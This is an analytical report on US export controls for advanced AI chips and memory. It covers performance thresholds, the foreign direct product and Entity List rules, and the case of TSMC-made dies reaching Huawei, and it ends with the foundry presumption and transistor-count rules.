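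The measure for HBM is memory bandwidth density, the bandwidth in gigabytes a second divided by the area of the stack or package in square millimetres. Memory above 2 requires a licence, but BIS also created a licence exception for memory below 3.3. A stack of HBM2, an older generation, delivers 256 gigabytes a second from about 92 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.8. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from a somewhat larger area, which gives roughly 7. As a result, HBM2 may still go to China for certain uses while HBM3 needs a licence, according to *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of BIS slides for exporters.

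The slides also indicate that a factory just outside the limits in BIS's December 2024 DRAM definition could still have made dies good enough for HBM3. After BIS corrected the cell-size and density limits in January 2025, a factory just outside them could make dies good enough only for HBM2.

3A090.c does not apply to memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, if the product's main function is processing. From 31 December 2024, a supplier therefore needed a licence to send China a loose stack of HBM3, but Nvidia did not need one to ship H20s there, although each contained 96 gigabytes of the same memory. The letter of April 2025 extended the licence requirement to H20s.

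### Fixed limits and rising ones

Regulators had already faced the problem of outdated limits when controlling exports of whole computers. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older measure with "adjusted peak performance", following an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls. Governments have since raised the limit from 0.75 units to 70 because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

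BIS has not raised the 4,800 limit on total processing performance (TPP) in 3A090.a since 2022. A chip at the limit has 96% of the A100's TPP, 30% of the H100's, 13% of the B200's and 9% of the B300's, using the National Law Review's figures of 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for the B300. The limit also affects gaming cards. To stay under it in the Chinese market, Nvidia reduced the TPP of its RTX 4090 to about 4,710 and, a generation later, that of its RTX 5090 to about 4,750.

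Chipmakers object that a fixed limit closes off more of the market each year. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) told BIS that overseas markets account for more than 80% of US semiconductor sales and help pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Other companies warned that foreign suppliers would make the lost sales instead. BIS conceded in 2023 that Chinese firms might gain an opportunity, but replied that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make.

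That reply has weakened with time. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so 4,800 is no longer the highest rating China can produce. But China still can't produce enough chips. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made abroad, against demand well above 5 million. So an American chip that only equals a Huawei chip would still add to China's total computing power.

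People who want tighter limits care about that total. They also argue that a chip can still do harm after a better one exists. If a certain amount of computing power is enough to help design a weapon, it will still be enough next year, and a limit that rises with the technology makes it cheaper to acquire. The argument for rising limits fits a different aim, keeping China a certain distance behind. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department made this argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's statement on the H200, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

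David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that dependence on American hardware would discourage Chinese companies from developing rival chips, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Critics of the decision to allow H200 sales to China feared that it would erode the American lead. Sacks's argument depends on Beijing allowing the purchases, which it has not done consistently. Beijing restricted H200 imports in January 2026 and had reportedly approved them by March, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that by November Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China.

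BIS could write the increases into a rule in advance, as it did in January 2025 with one of the transistor limits for foundries, which rises on set dates. Companies could then plan their products, but officials would have to guess the pace of progress years ahead. Tying the limit to a percentage of the best American chip would avoid the guess, but the result would depend heavily on the measure used. The H200's TPP is 29% of the B300's, very close to the 30% of an H100 that BIS allowed in 2022. However, the B300's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the H200 has 44% of the B300's computing power, and it has 60% of the B300's memory bandwidth.

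## How US law reaches chips made abroad

A performance limit matters only for chips that US law covers. Suppose a German company designs an AI processor with a TPP of 10,000, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys it. No party to the sale is American and the processor never enters the United States. *Part 734* of BIS's EAR sets the tests for whether US law still applies. An item that meets any of them is "subject to the EAR", though it may not require a licence.

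### US origin and US content

Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods on their way from one foreign country to another. If a freight company routes the German processors through Anchorage, US law applies to the shipment. Goods of US origin stay subject to the EAR wherever they are. Applied Materials wrongly treated machines it finished in South Korea as foreign.

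The German processor is foreign-made, so the seller checks its American content. A foreign product comes under the EAR if controlled US-origin parts make up more than a set share of its value, called the de minimis level. The level is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed ones, such as Iran and North Korea. The share includes only parts that would need a licence if sent to the destination on their own.

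Suppose a finished board containing the processor sells for $20,000 and includes $3,000 of controlled US-origin parts. The US share is 15%, so this test leaves a sale to Malaysia outside US law. If the same parts counted for other destinations, a sale to China would also fall outside US law under this test, but a sale to Iran would be covered. Because the test measures value, a product can pass if the manufacturer replaces American parts or if the rest of the product is expensive.

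For some goods BIS has set no minimum, so any amount of the specified US content brings them under US export controls. The November 2026 rule also removes the de minimis allowance for goods intended for restricted data-centre use. Holland & Knight explain that a company shipping foreign-made servers containing controlled US-origin chips cannot rely on the allowance if it has reason to know that the servers will be used that way.

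### The foreign direct product rules

The German processor is still subject to the EAR, because of how TSMC made it. A foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. An item can qualify in two ways:

- It is the "direct product" of US technology or software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table for exporters, defines this as the immediate product of using that technology or software.
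- It comes from a factory that is itself such a direct product, or from a factory with a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment.

One essential machine can therefore bring a foundry's chips under the rule, even if the machine was built outside the United States, as long as its design came from US technology. To avoid the rule, the foundry would have to replace every such machine on its production line.

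A product made abroad with American tools comes under US law only if it also meets other conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes each rule as aimed at a specific combination of items, destinations, end users or end uses. Its August 2024 table listed ten rules, including ones for spacecraft, Russia and Iran. BIS added two for chipmaking equipment that December. The AI Diffusion Rule added another in January 2025, for the trained parameters of AI models, and BIS deleted it in November 2026.

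The advanced-computing rule of October 2022 covers chips classified under 3A090 and computers that contain them. The German processor, with a TPP of 10,000, is well within its scope. The rule also has a destination test. In August 2024 the test covered goods bound for most countries in three of the EAR's country groups, which list countries that raise national security concerns, raise missile technology concerns or are under an arms embargo (group D:5). It also covered goods for companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the test to the whole world.

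The November 2026 rule ended the worldwide licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, it restored the earlier requirements for the three groups and added Malaysia and four other countries. Whoever ships the German processors from Taiwan therefore needs a BIS licence, unless the Malaysian operator qualifies for the exemption for companies with a US headquarters or parent.

### Entity List footnotes

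Suppose TSMC makes a simple 28 nm chip that controls a phone's display. The chip is far below the limits in 3A090, and most buyers in Malaysia could buy it without a licence. But the order may need a licence if it involves certain organisations on the Entity List. BIS marks these organisations with a numbered footnote, and each footnote brings more foreign-made goods under US law.

| Rule | Foreign-made goods covered | Who or what brings a sale within it |
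|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | Chips in 3A090 and computers containing them | Certain destinations, or a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Footnote 1 | Any item made with specified US technology or equipment | A footnote 1 organisation |
| Footnote 4 | Any item made with a slightly longer list of US technology or equipment | A footnote 4 organisation |
| Footnote 5 | Most controlled chipmaking equipment | A footnote 5 organisation, or a factory in a D:5 country or Macau making advanced-node logic or DRAM |

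BIS wrote the footnote 1 rule in 2020 for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and its affiliates. It applies if one of these companies takes part in the transaction, for example as purchaser or end user, or if the seller knows that the item will go into something one of them makes, buys or orders. A supplier that has never dealt with Huawei may therefore need a licence to sell display chips to a Malaysian factory that builds Huawei's phones.

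According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, footnote 4 applies the approach used against Huawei to Chinese organisations allegedly involved in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. BIS applied the footnote to 28 organisations in October 2022, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (2022).

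Footnote 5, which concerns chipmaking equipment, followed in December 2024. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports that 16 organisations received the footnote 5 designation. By April 2026 the rule also covered equipment for factories that make advanced-node logic or DRAM in China and the other D:5 countries, whether or not BIS has listed the factory's owner.

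The footnote 5 rule goes further than the others because it can cover a machine that merely contains a chip made with US technology. BIS tells exporters to presume that chipmaking machines contain such chips. A companion rule for the most sensitive equipment works the same way, and according to Mondaq, the two rules together cover virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. BIS exempts equipment from some allied countries.

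BIS applied footnote 1 to products that Bosch, the German engineering company, made in Germany. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software using equipment and microcontrollers that BIS considered direct products of US technology. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, so it needed US licences. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS fined Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 and blamed the violations on a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to handle the 2020 rule. Bosch had reported the matter itself, and the Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges.

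Bosch could inspect its own factories, but a distributor further down the chain may not know which machines made a chip. BIS offers a model certificate in which the supplier states whether the item would be subject to the EAR in future sales. It warns that a certificate does not complete the buyer's checks.

### Letters to single companies

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. It tells the company, usually by letter, that a particular item needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect once the company is told. Under Part 734, BIS can use such a notice to bring foreign-made goods under the EAR. Only two senior officials may issue the notice or direct that it be issued. BIS must follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days. A company that has received no notice must still obey the published rules.

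The November 2026 rule provides for the same kind of notice when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will reach a restricted data centre, according to the National Law Review.

These "is informed" letters let BIS act quickly against a new product, as the US government did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. But a letter to Nvidia does not bind its competitors, and customers cannot look up the letter's terms. That is hard to reconcile with Congress's principle that people outside the government should understand what is controlled.

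### Limits on US persons

Some of the controls apply to people instead of goods. Since 12 October 2022, US persons, who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, have needed a licence to support factories in China that develop or make certain advanced chips, even when the items involved are outside the EAR. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) notes that the rule applies wherever the person is. Since November 2023, BIS has exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless Chinese or other D:5 owners hold a majority of the company. An American engineer at a Japanese equipment maker can therefore usually service a machine in such a factory without a licence, if the machine is outside the EAR. An American doing the same job for a Chinese equipment maker would need one.

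This control would not affect the German company's sale to Malaysia, because the buyer isn't making chips. It mainly covers factories that other controls could miss because they buy equipment without US content, but that still need experienced people to run it.

### Who owns the buyer

If the Malaysian operator is a subsidiary of a Chinese group, the shipper needs a licence for that reason too. This headquarters and ultimate-parent test has applied to advanced chips since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the test remained fully in force. Some companies may have thought that BIS had dropped it along with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. In the 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

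The 2023 rule applies to chips "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In November 2026 BIS stated that these words had always covered others besides the company receiving the chips, including an indirect purchaser and a remote user that takes more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations. The National Law Review criticised the interpretation as retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. The objection seems fair, since a company could have read the rule carefully and still missed the requirement.

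The Entity List has traditionally worked by name. If BIS listed a company, a legally separate subsidiary that it had not listed could still buy. The affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, would extend the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed organisations. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* sets out how the ownership test works:

- Stakes are added together, so listed owners with 30% and 20% reach the threshold.
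- Ownership counts and control does not. A company in which a listed organisation holds 49% and appoints the whole board is not automatically covered.
- The rule leaves out US companies, whoever owns them.

The threshold applies separately at each level of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the rule covers both B and C, even though the listed company's economic share of C is only 25%.

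Footnotes also pass from owners to the companies they own. If an organisation with footnote 4 owns 10% of a buyer and an ordinary listed organisation owns 40%, their stakes total 50%, so the footnote 4 rule would apply to the buyer despite the footnoted owner's small stake.

This would make it much harder to get around the Entity List by setting up a new subsidiary. It would also mean that no published list named every restricted company, so exporters would have to investigate who owns each foreign customer. Corporate records in many countries make that difficult.

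BIS suspended the 50% rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule's substance. The National Law Review gives 10 January as the effective date, a day earlier than Dechert's account implies. The restrictions will return automatically unless BIS acts again. A company cannot tell from the regulation alone that the rule is suspended, because the copy BIS had online in April 2026 still contained the 50% wording.

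The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending restrictions on rare earth exports (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

### Orders placed inside the United States

An American company that buys AI processors from an American supplier for use in the United States normally needs no licence. The processors are subject to the EAR, but nobody exports them, reexports them or transfers them abroad. The supplier must refuse the sale if it knows the buyer plans to export them unlawfully.

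The hypothetical rule that no one may order sub-nanometre components without authorisation would have almost the opposite reach. A university in Texas would need permission to order a chip for its own laboratory. The rule might not cover the Malaysian order, despite the words "no one", because US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. To cover foreign orders, the legislator would have to specify a connection with the United States, and would end up writing tests of origin, content and manufacture like those in the EAR.

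US law does control some domestic chip orders, but for a different purpose. Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023 will prohibit federal agencies from buying products and services that include chips from the Chinese makers SMIC, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027, five years after the act became law. In February 2026 the FAR Council (2026), which writes the federal procurement rules, proposed a regulation to implement part of the section.

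Section 5949 is meant to keep Chinese chips out of US government systems, unlike export controls, which are meant to keep powerful chips away from China. It has no node or performance threshold, so it covers a basic SMIC power-management chip as well as an advanced processor. Private American buyers may still order from the three companies for their own use, but government contractors will have to find out who made the chips in their products, and the chipmaker may be several suppliers away.

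### Objections to the reach of US law

Foreign governments have objected to this kind of control for decades. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology to a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not use them to claim authority over companies in Europe. A Dutch court ordered one American-owned company to deliver its goods despite the US ban. The administration lifted the restrictions that November.

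The same objection applies to the German processor. International law usually lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do, and the sale to Malaysia involves neither. A state may also act against some foreign conduct that threatens its security, but governments disagree about how far that principle extends to ordinary commerce. China's government calls the US controls "long-arm jurisdiction."

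The US government replies partly that the controls are necessary, because factories abroad make many of the chips in question with American software and tools, and a control that stopped at the US border would miss them. The Bureau of Industry and Security also argues that the Export Control Reform Act is meant to restrict products of US technology that could undermine national security, and says it designed the rules to avoid significant disruption to commercial supply chains. This is an answer on authority under US law, but foreign governments do not have to accept it.

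US legal authority over remote access is also in some doubt. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the November 2026 rule. BIS (2026) presented that rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Its best legal argument is probably that the computing service is a use of a controlled chip, so BIS is still regulating the chip's use. The courts may take a long time to settle the point, because the act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the judicial review that federal agencies usually face.

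BIS has leverage over foreign companies even where their governments dispute its authority. It can put a company on the Entity List or issue an order denying it American goods and technology, which few chipmakers could operate without for long. This leverage gives foreign companies a reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

It has also given China a model to copy. In October 2025 Beijing announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Beijing suspended this requirement, along with other measures, in the deal over the affiliates rule.

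## How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei

Since 2020, the footnote 1 rule has barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a US licence, and TSMC says it stopped supplying the company in mid-September of that year. But in October 2024, news organisations reported that a Huawei AI processor contained a die made by TSMC. The order had apparently come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on any US restricted list at the time.

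The US government has not published findings on what happened. Most of the public evidence comes from a laboratory that took the processor apart, short statements by the companies, and reporters' unnamed sources. Members of Congress have since described the case in stronger terms, but they relied mostly on the same reporting.

### What the laboratory found

The processor was the Ascend 910B, then widely seen as the most advanced AI chip that a Chinese company was mass-producing. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal (2025), that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles chips to study them, had found a TSMC die inside a 910B. TechInsights (2025) has confirmed that it analysed the 910B's package and die in 2024.

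Ascend processors combine several dies. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, the original Ascend 910 of 2019 had one compute die, one input/output die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The compute die does the arithmetic and largely determines a processor's TPP. In a letter to BIS published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that TSMC had made a compute die for both the 910B and its successor, the 910C.

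A laboratory can often use a die's dimensions and layers to identify the foundry that made it, but not the customer who ordered it. The link to Sophgo comes from people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei had told Bloomberg the 910B did not exist.

### From TSMC's notice to the Entity List

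A Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP that TSMC discovered on 11 October 2024 that chips made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. The official said TSMC then stopped shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024).

About a week later The Information, a US news site, reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made smartphone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC responded that it had a robust system for monitoring exports, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported. On 23 October it added that it had contacted the Commerce Department on its own initiative and was not aware of being under investigation. TSMC later said the problem involved one type of chip.

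Reporters soon identified the customer as Xiamen Sophgo, an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo said on its website it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a Huawei "front company", but Sophgo's denial could be true despite the matching die, since a third company could have passed the dies on without Sophgo's knowledge. That would be harder to believe if Huawei had designed the die, because Sophgo would then have had to get the design from someone else.

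In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips made at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. The order, an "is informed" letter, covered Chinese customers generally, which suggests that officials thought the problem extended beyond Sophgo. In early 2025 TSMC dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible export violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

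On 15 January 2025 BIS announced that it was adding 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore. TrendForce's *Biden Tightens Control on 14/16nm Chip Exports* (2025) cites a Reuters count of 27 for that day, which is higher because it includes further listings such as the AI developer Zhipu.

The listing does not establish that Sophgo supplied Huawei. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), officials accused Sophgo of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's chipmaking goals, but did not mention Huawei. A committee of several departments can list an organisation by majority vote if there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation poses a significant risk to US interests, which is a lower standard than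 a court would apply.

### How many dies TSMC delivered

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US research institute RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies matching the design Sophgo ordered, and that they "likely" reached Huawei. Reuters reported the figure in April 2025 without explaining how Heim had calculated it. The research firm SemiAnalysis valued the wafers TSMC made for Sophgo at about $500 million.

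The estimates of $500 million and three million dies are at least compatible. At $10,000 per 7 nm wafer, a commonly cited price, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, so three million dies would mean 60 per wafer. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 75 to 90 dies of 600 to 700 square millimetres, a typical size for a large AI processor. Some dies on every wafer are defective, so 60 working dies per wafer is plausible.

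This checks the arithmetic but is not independent evidence. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited Reuters when she wrote to BIS of "potentially millions" of chips. Moolenaar had also relied on Reuters for the figure of nearly three million in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). Neither TSMC nor BIS has published a number.

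Each 910C contains two compute dies, so three million dies could make 1.5 million of those processors if none failed in packaging. Dies also keep well in storage. According to Moolenaar's 2025 letter, TechInsights examined the 910C that year and still found TSMC-made parts, along with components from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC's decision to stop shipments in October 2024 could therefore cut off new dies without affecting those Huawei already had, and these existing dies matter for any estimate of how many processors Huawei could make by itself.

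### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation. The law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion based on SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million.

Past settlements differ too much to suggest one likely penalty for TSMC. Seagate, a US maker of disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of drives shipped to Huawei, or about 27% of their value. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments. Seagate's rate would give TSMC a penalty of about $136 million on $500 million of wafers.

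The timing of TSMC's notice could affect the size of any penalty. BIS treats companies more leniently if they disclose a violation before the government learns of it, so officials may need to establish whether TSMC contacted them before their own inquiry began. They also have to consider the diplomatic effects. When Reuters reported the possible penalty, the United States and Taiwan were about to negotiate over tariffs, and TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in American factories.

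BIS usually begins a public case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives it 30 days to respond. By early December 2026, no charge against TSMC or settlement with it had become public. In December 2025 Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but cited only the Reuters report of a possible fine. In August 2026 he still called the penalty "potential".

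### Why the checks did not stop the order

TSMC could have stopped the order if it had connected Sophgo with Huawei. Checking customers' names against the Entity List would not have revealed the connection, because BIS did not list Sophgo until after the discovery. Al Bayan's *واشنطن تشدد الخناق على الرقائق الصينية* (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reports that by November 2026 TSMC was also checking customers' owners, main shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. An ownership check might still have missed the connection, since none of the reporting identifies a Huawei stake in Sophgo. A check on packaging and shipping might have been more likely to find it, depending on where the dies went after they left TSMC.

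TSMC could also have stopped the order by recognising what the die could do, even without knowing that Huawei was involved. Sophgo is headquartered in China, so TSMC needed a licence to send it any chip covered by 3A090.a. The 910C's TPP is about 12,000, or about 6,000 for each of its two compute dies, well above the limit of 4,800. Heim told Reuters that, judging by the design, TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China. It is less clear whether dies shipped before November 2023 needed a licence, because the older rule covered only chips that had fast links as well as a high TPP. Moolenaar dates the deliveries to 2023 and 2024, so BIS may have to apply both versions of the rule.

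Foundries relied heavily on chip designers to classify the chips they ordered. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, whose lead author is a former TSMC lawyer, explains that Chinese companies could obtain controlled chips by giving the foundry the wrong classification. Moolenaar argues that Sophgo got its dies this way, but what Sophgo told TSMC about them is not public.

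BIS had foreseen the problem of false classifications. In October 2023 it gave foundries a warning sign called Red Flag 19. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry had to treat it as very likely to need a licence, whatever the customer claimed, and investigate. If the foundry could not resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

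The transistor threshold was too high. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. Computing power per transistor varies between chips. Nvidia's H100 has about one and a half times as many transistors as the older A100 (80 billion against 54.2 billion) but more than three times the TPP. The table estimates the TPP of chips of different sizes, assuming the same TPP per transistor as the A100 or the H100.

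| Transistors | TPP at the A100's rate | TPP at the H100's rate | Over 50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 7,370 | 15,830 | Yes |
| 49 billion | 4,510 | 9,700 | No |
| 25 billion | 2,300 | 4,950 | No |

If these chips also matched the A100 or H100 in performance density, 3A090.a would cover all of them under the October 2023 limits, including those with a TPP below 4,800. A threshold of 50 billion transistors fits the A100 quite well, since a chip with the same TPP per transistor needs about 52 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800. A chip that matches the H100's TPP per transistor needs only about 24 billion. A designer who achieved the H100's rate could therefore reach twice the TPP limit and still stay below the transistor threshold, which BIS had published.

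TSMC could also easily miss the second half of the test, high-bandwidth memory, because a customer could buy the memory elsewhere and have a packaging company add it to TSMC's die. The packaging company could also join two dies of 30 billion transistors each, taking the product over the transistor threshold after the dies had left TSMC.

It is unclear whether separate packaging, or a contract that barred TSMC from examining the design file, hid the performance of Sophgo's chip. TSMC has not published the die's transistor count, the terms of the contract or the name of the company that packaged the dies.

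An order for dies with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still be unlawful, and TSMC had other reasons for suspicion. Tom's Hardware argues that a design with tens of billions of transistors, which is expensive to develop, should have raised alarms when it came from a little-known affiliate of a mining-hardware company. The size of the order supports this. If TSMC made $500 million of wafers for Sophgo over two years, Sophgo was spending about $250 million a year, while customers outside TSMC's top ten spent an average of about $50 million each in 2025. A foundry could reasonably ask a customer of that size which products the dies were for and where it sold them.

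In TSMC's defence, the order made up only about 0.3% of its combined revenue for 2023 and 2024, and companies linked to mining hardware do buy advanced chips in bulk. Many people also underestimated the risk. In October 2024, Tom's Hardware considered it impossible for Huawei to pass off such a complex design as an intermediary's own.

Some legislators doubted that the January 2025 foundry rule, with its presumption about small-node chips, was enough to prevent a repeat. In June 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim urged BIS to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Nellis, 2026, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*). The following month Warren warned that Huawei could repeat the scheme through an intermediary in a third country, because BIS had not confirmed that it was enforcing the licence requirement on which the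 presumption depended.

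## What a foundry must presume about an order

Until January 2025, a foundry could usually accept a customer's description of a chip unless something about the order looked suspicious. Under the foundry rule issued that month, a foundry must assume that a small-node logic chip is a controlled AI processor, and it may drop that assumption only if it has certain kinds of evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules".

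The hypothetical ban on unauthorised orders has no such rule. It would require customers to get permission, but it would not specify how a foundry should handle a customer who says that a chip is too weak to need it.

### The steps

The presumption is in Note 1 to 3A090.a, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in full in a February 2025 correction. A foundry works through it in this order:

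1. It checks whether the order is for a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. Memory chips and planar 28 nm chips are outside the presumption.
2. If the chip meets that description, the foundry presumes that it belongs under 3A090.a and that it was designed or marketed for data centres.
3. The foundry looks for evidence from the designer or from whoever packages the chip. Note 1 accepts three kinds.
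4. If it has none of them, it must comply with every licence requirement that applies to 3A090.a chips.

Without the words about data centres, a customer could avoid entry 3A090 just by telling the foundry that a chip was for phones, because the entry leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not meant for data centres.

Only foundries and packaging companies (OSATs) must make this presumption. A distributor that buys finished phone processors, for example, can classify them by their actual performance. The presumption no longer applies once the chip is inside a product that the control list classifies as a computer. In practice, it mostly affects shipments from a foundry to a chip designer or a packaging company.

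### Three ways to overcome the presumption

Under paragraph a of Note 1, the foundry may rely on the designer's own figures if the designer is approved or authorised. The US government vets approved designers and lists them by name. An authorised designer qualifies mainly by where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Either kind of designer must give the foundry a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that the chip falls outside 3A090.a.

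This route has no transistor limit. Apple is an approved designer, so its datasheet is enough even for the M2 Ultra, a desktop processor with 134 billion transistors.

Authorised status was due to become temporary in April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change until 31 December.

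Paragraph b covers chips the foundry packages itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The foundry can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit. BIS trusts this attestation because a foundry that does its own packaging knows which dies went into the product.

Under paragraph c, an approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation. BIS vetted 24 packaging companies for its first list, including TSMC and Samsung. A foundry that sends bare dies to a company outside the list cannot rely on that company's count.

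Before November 2026, paragraphs b and c did not depend on who had designed the chip. A Chinese designer could not be approved or authorised, but Note 1 still allowed TSMC to make the designer's chip without a licence if the transistor count was low enough and a qualifying company packaged it.

### Counting the transistors

The area method in Note 1 multiplies the transistor density of the process by the area of each small-node or non-planar logic die in the package, then adds the results. The total must be below a basic limit of 30 billion transistors.

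Suppose a company orders a processor for car cameras with a 150 mm² die, made on a process that can fit 100 million transistors into each square millimetre. The count is 150 × 100 million = 15 billion, so the chip passes. If the company puts two of these dies into one package, the total is exactly 30 billion and the package fails. A single 150 mm² die made on TSMC's 3 nm process, at about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, would also fail.

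The two-die package might still pass if the foundry counted the transistors actually drawn in the design file. If each die had 13 billion, the total would be 26 billion. But the foundry must include both "active and passive" transistors, which seems to cover at least some of the dummy transistors that the industry asked BIS to leave out. The foundry would also need the customer's consent if a contract bars it from analysing the file.

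Any ordinary single-die chip made at 16 nm meets the limit of 30 billion transistors, provided the foundry or an approved OSAT packages it. At about 29 million transistors per square millimetre, a die would need to be larger than 1,000 square millimetres to reach 30 billion, and a lithography machine cannot print a die that large in one exposure.

The limit rises over time for packages without high-bandwidth memory. The table gives the limits in billions of transistors, using the years in the February 2025 text.

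| Year of shipment | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | 30, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | 30 | 40 |

For chips without HBM, BIS set a limit of 35 billion transistors for shipments completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", but it left out 2028. Read literally, the rule drops the limit back to 30 billion for that year, so a foundry could ship a 33-billion-transistor chip in December 2027 but not the following month. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last two years. Chip projects take years to plan, so a clarification would already help designers.

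Paragraph d has a worse drafting problem. It is meant to set out when the presumption remains in place, and BIS's January 2025 explanation referred to chips *exceeding* the transistor limit. But the February text requires the foundry to presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* the limit. Read alone, that would cancel paragraphs b and c, which let the foundry clear those same chips. The only sensible reading is that BIS reversed the comparison by mistake.

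### Powerful chips below the limit

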